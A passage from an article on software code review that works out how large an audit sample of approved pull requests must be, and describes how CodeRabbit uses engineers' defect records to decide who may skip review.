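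An audit takes changes that a reviewer has already approved and has someone else examine a random sample, without the descriptions. If a share *r* of the approvals is faulty and the auditor catches a share *d* of the faults, the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r* × *d*)

If 5% of pull requests are faulty and the auditor catches half the faults, *n* is 119. A small team may need months to approve that many pull requests, and finding no faults in an audit of ten would mean very little. Auditing only changes to sensitive code makes the job smaller.

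CodeRabbit says it uses a person's record in a similar way. According to Kerner, most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, but it tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the option to skip review until their record improves. This gives people a reason to be honest about risk, but only if someone finds the defects, and only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production. A team could get better information by occasionally planting a faulty change with a reassuring description, after telling reviewers that it does this, and blocking the merge if one of them approves it.
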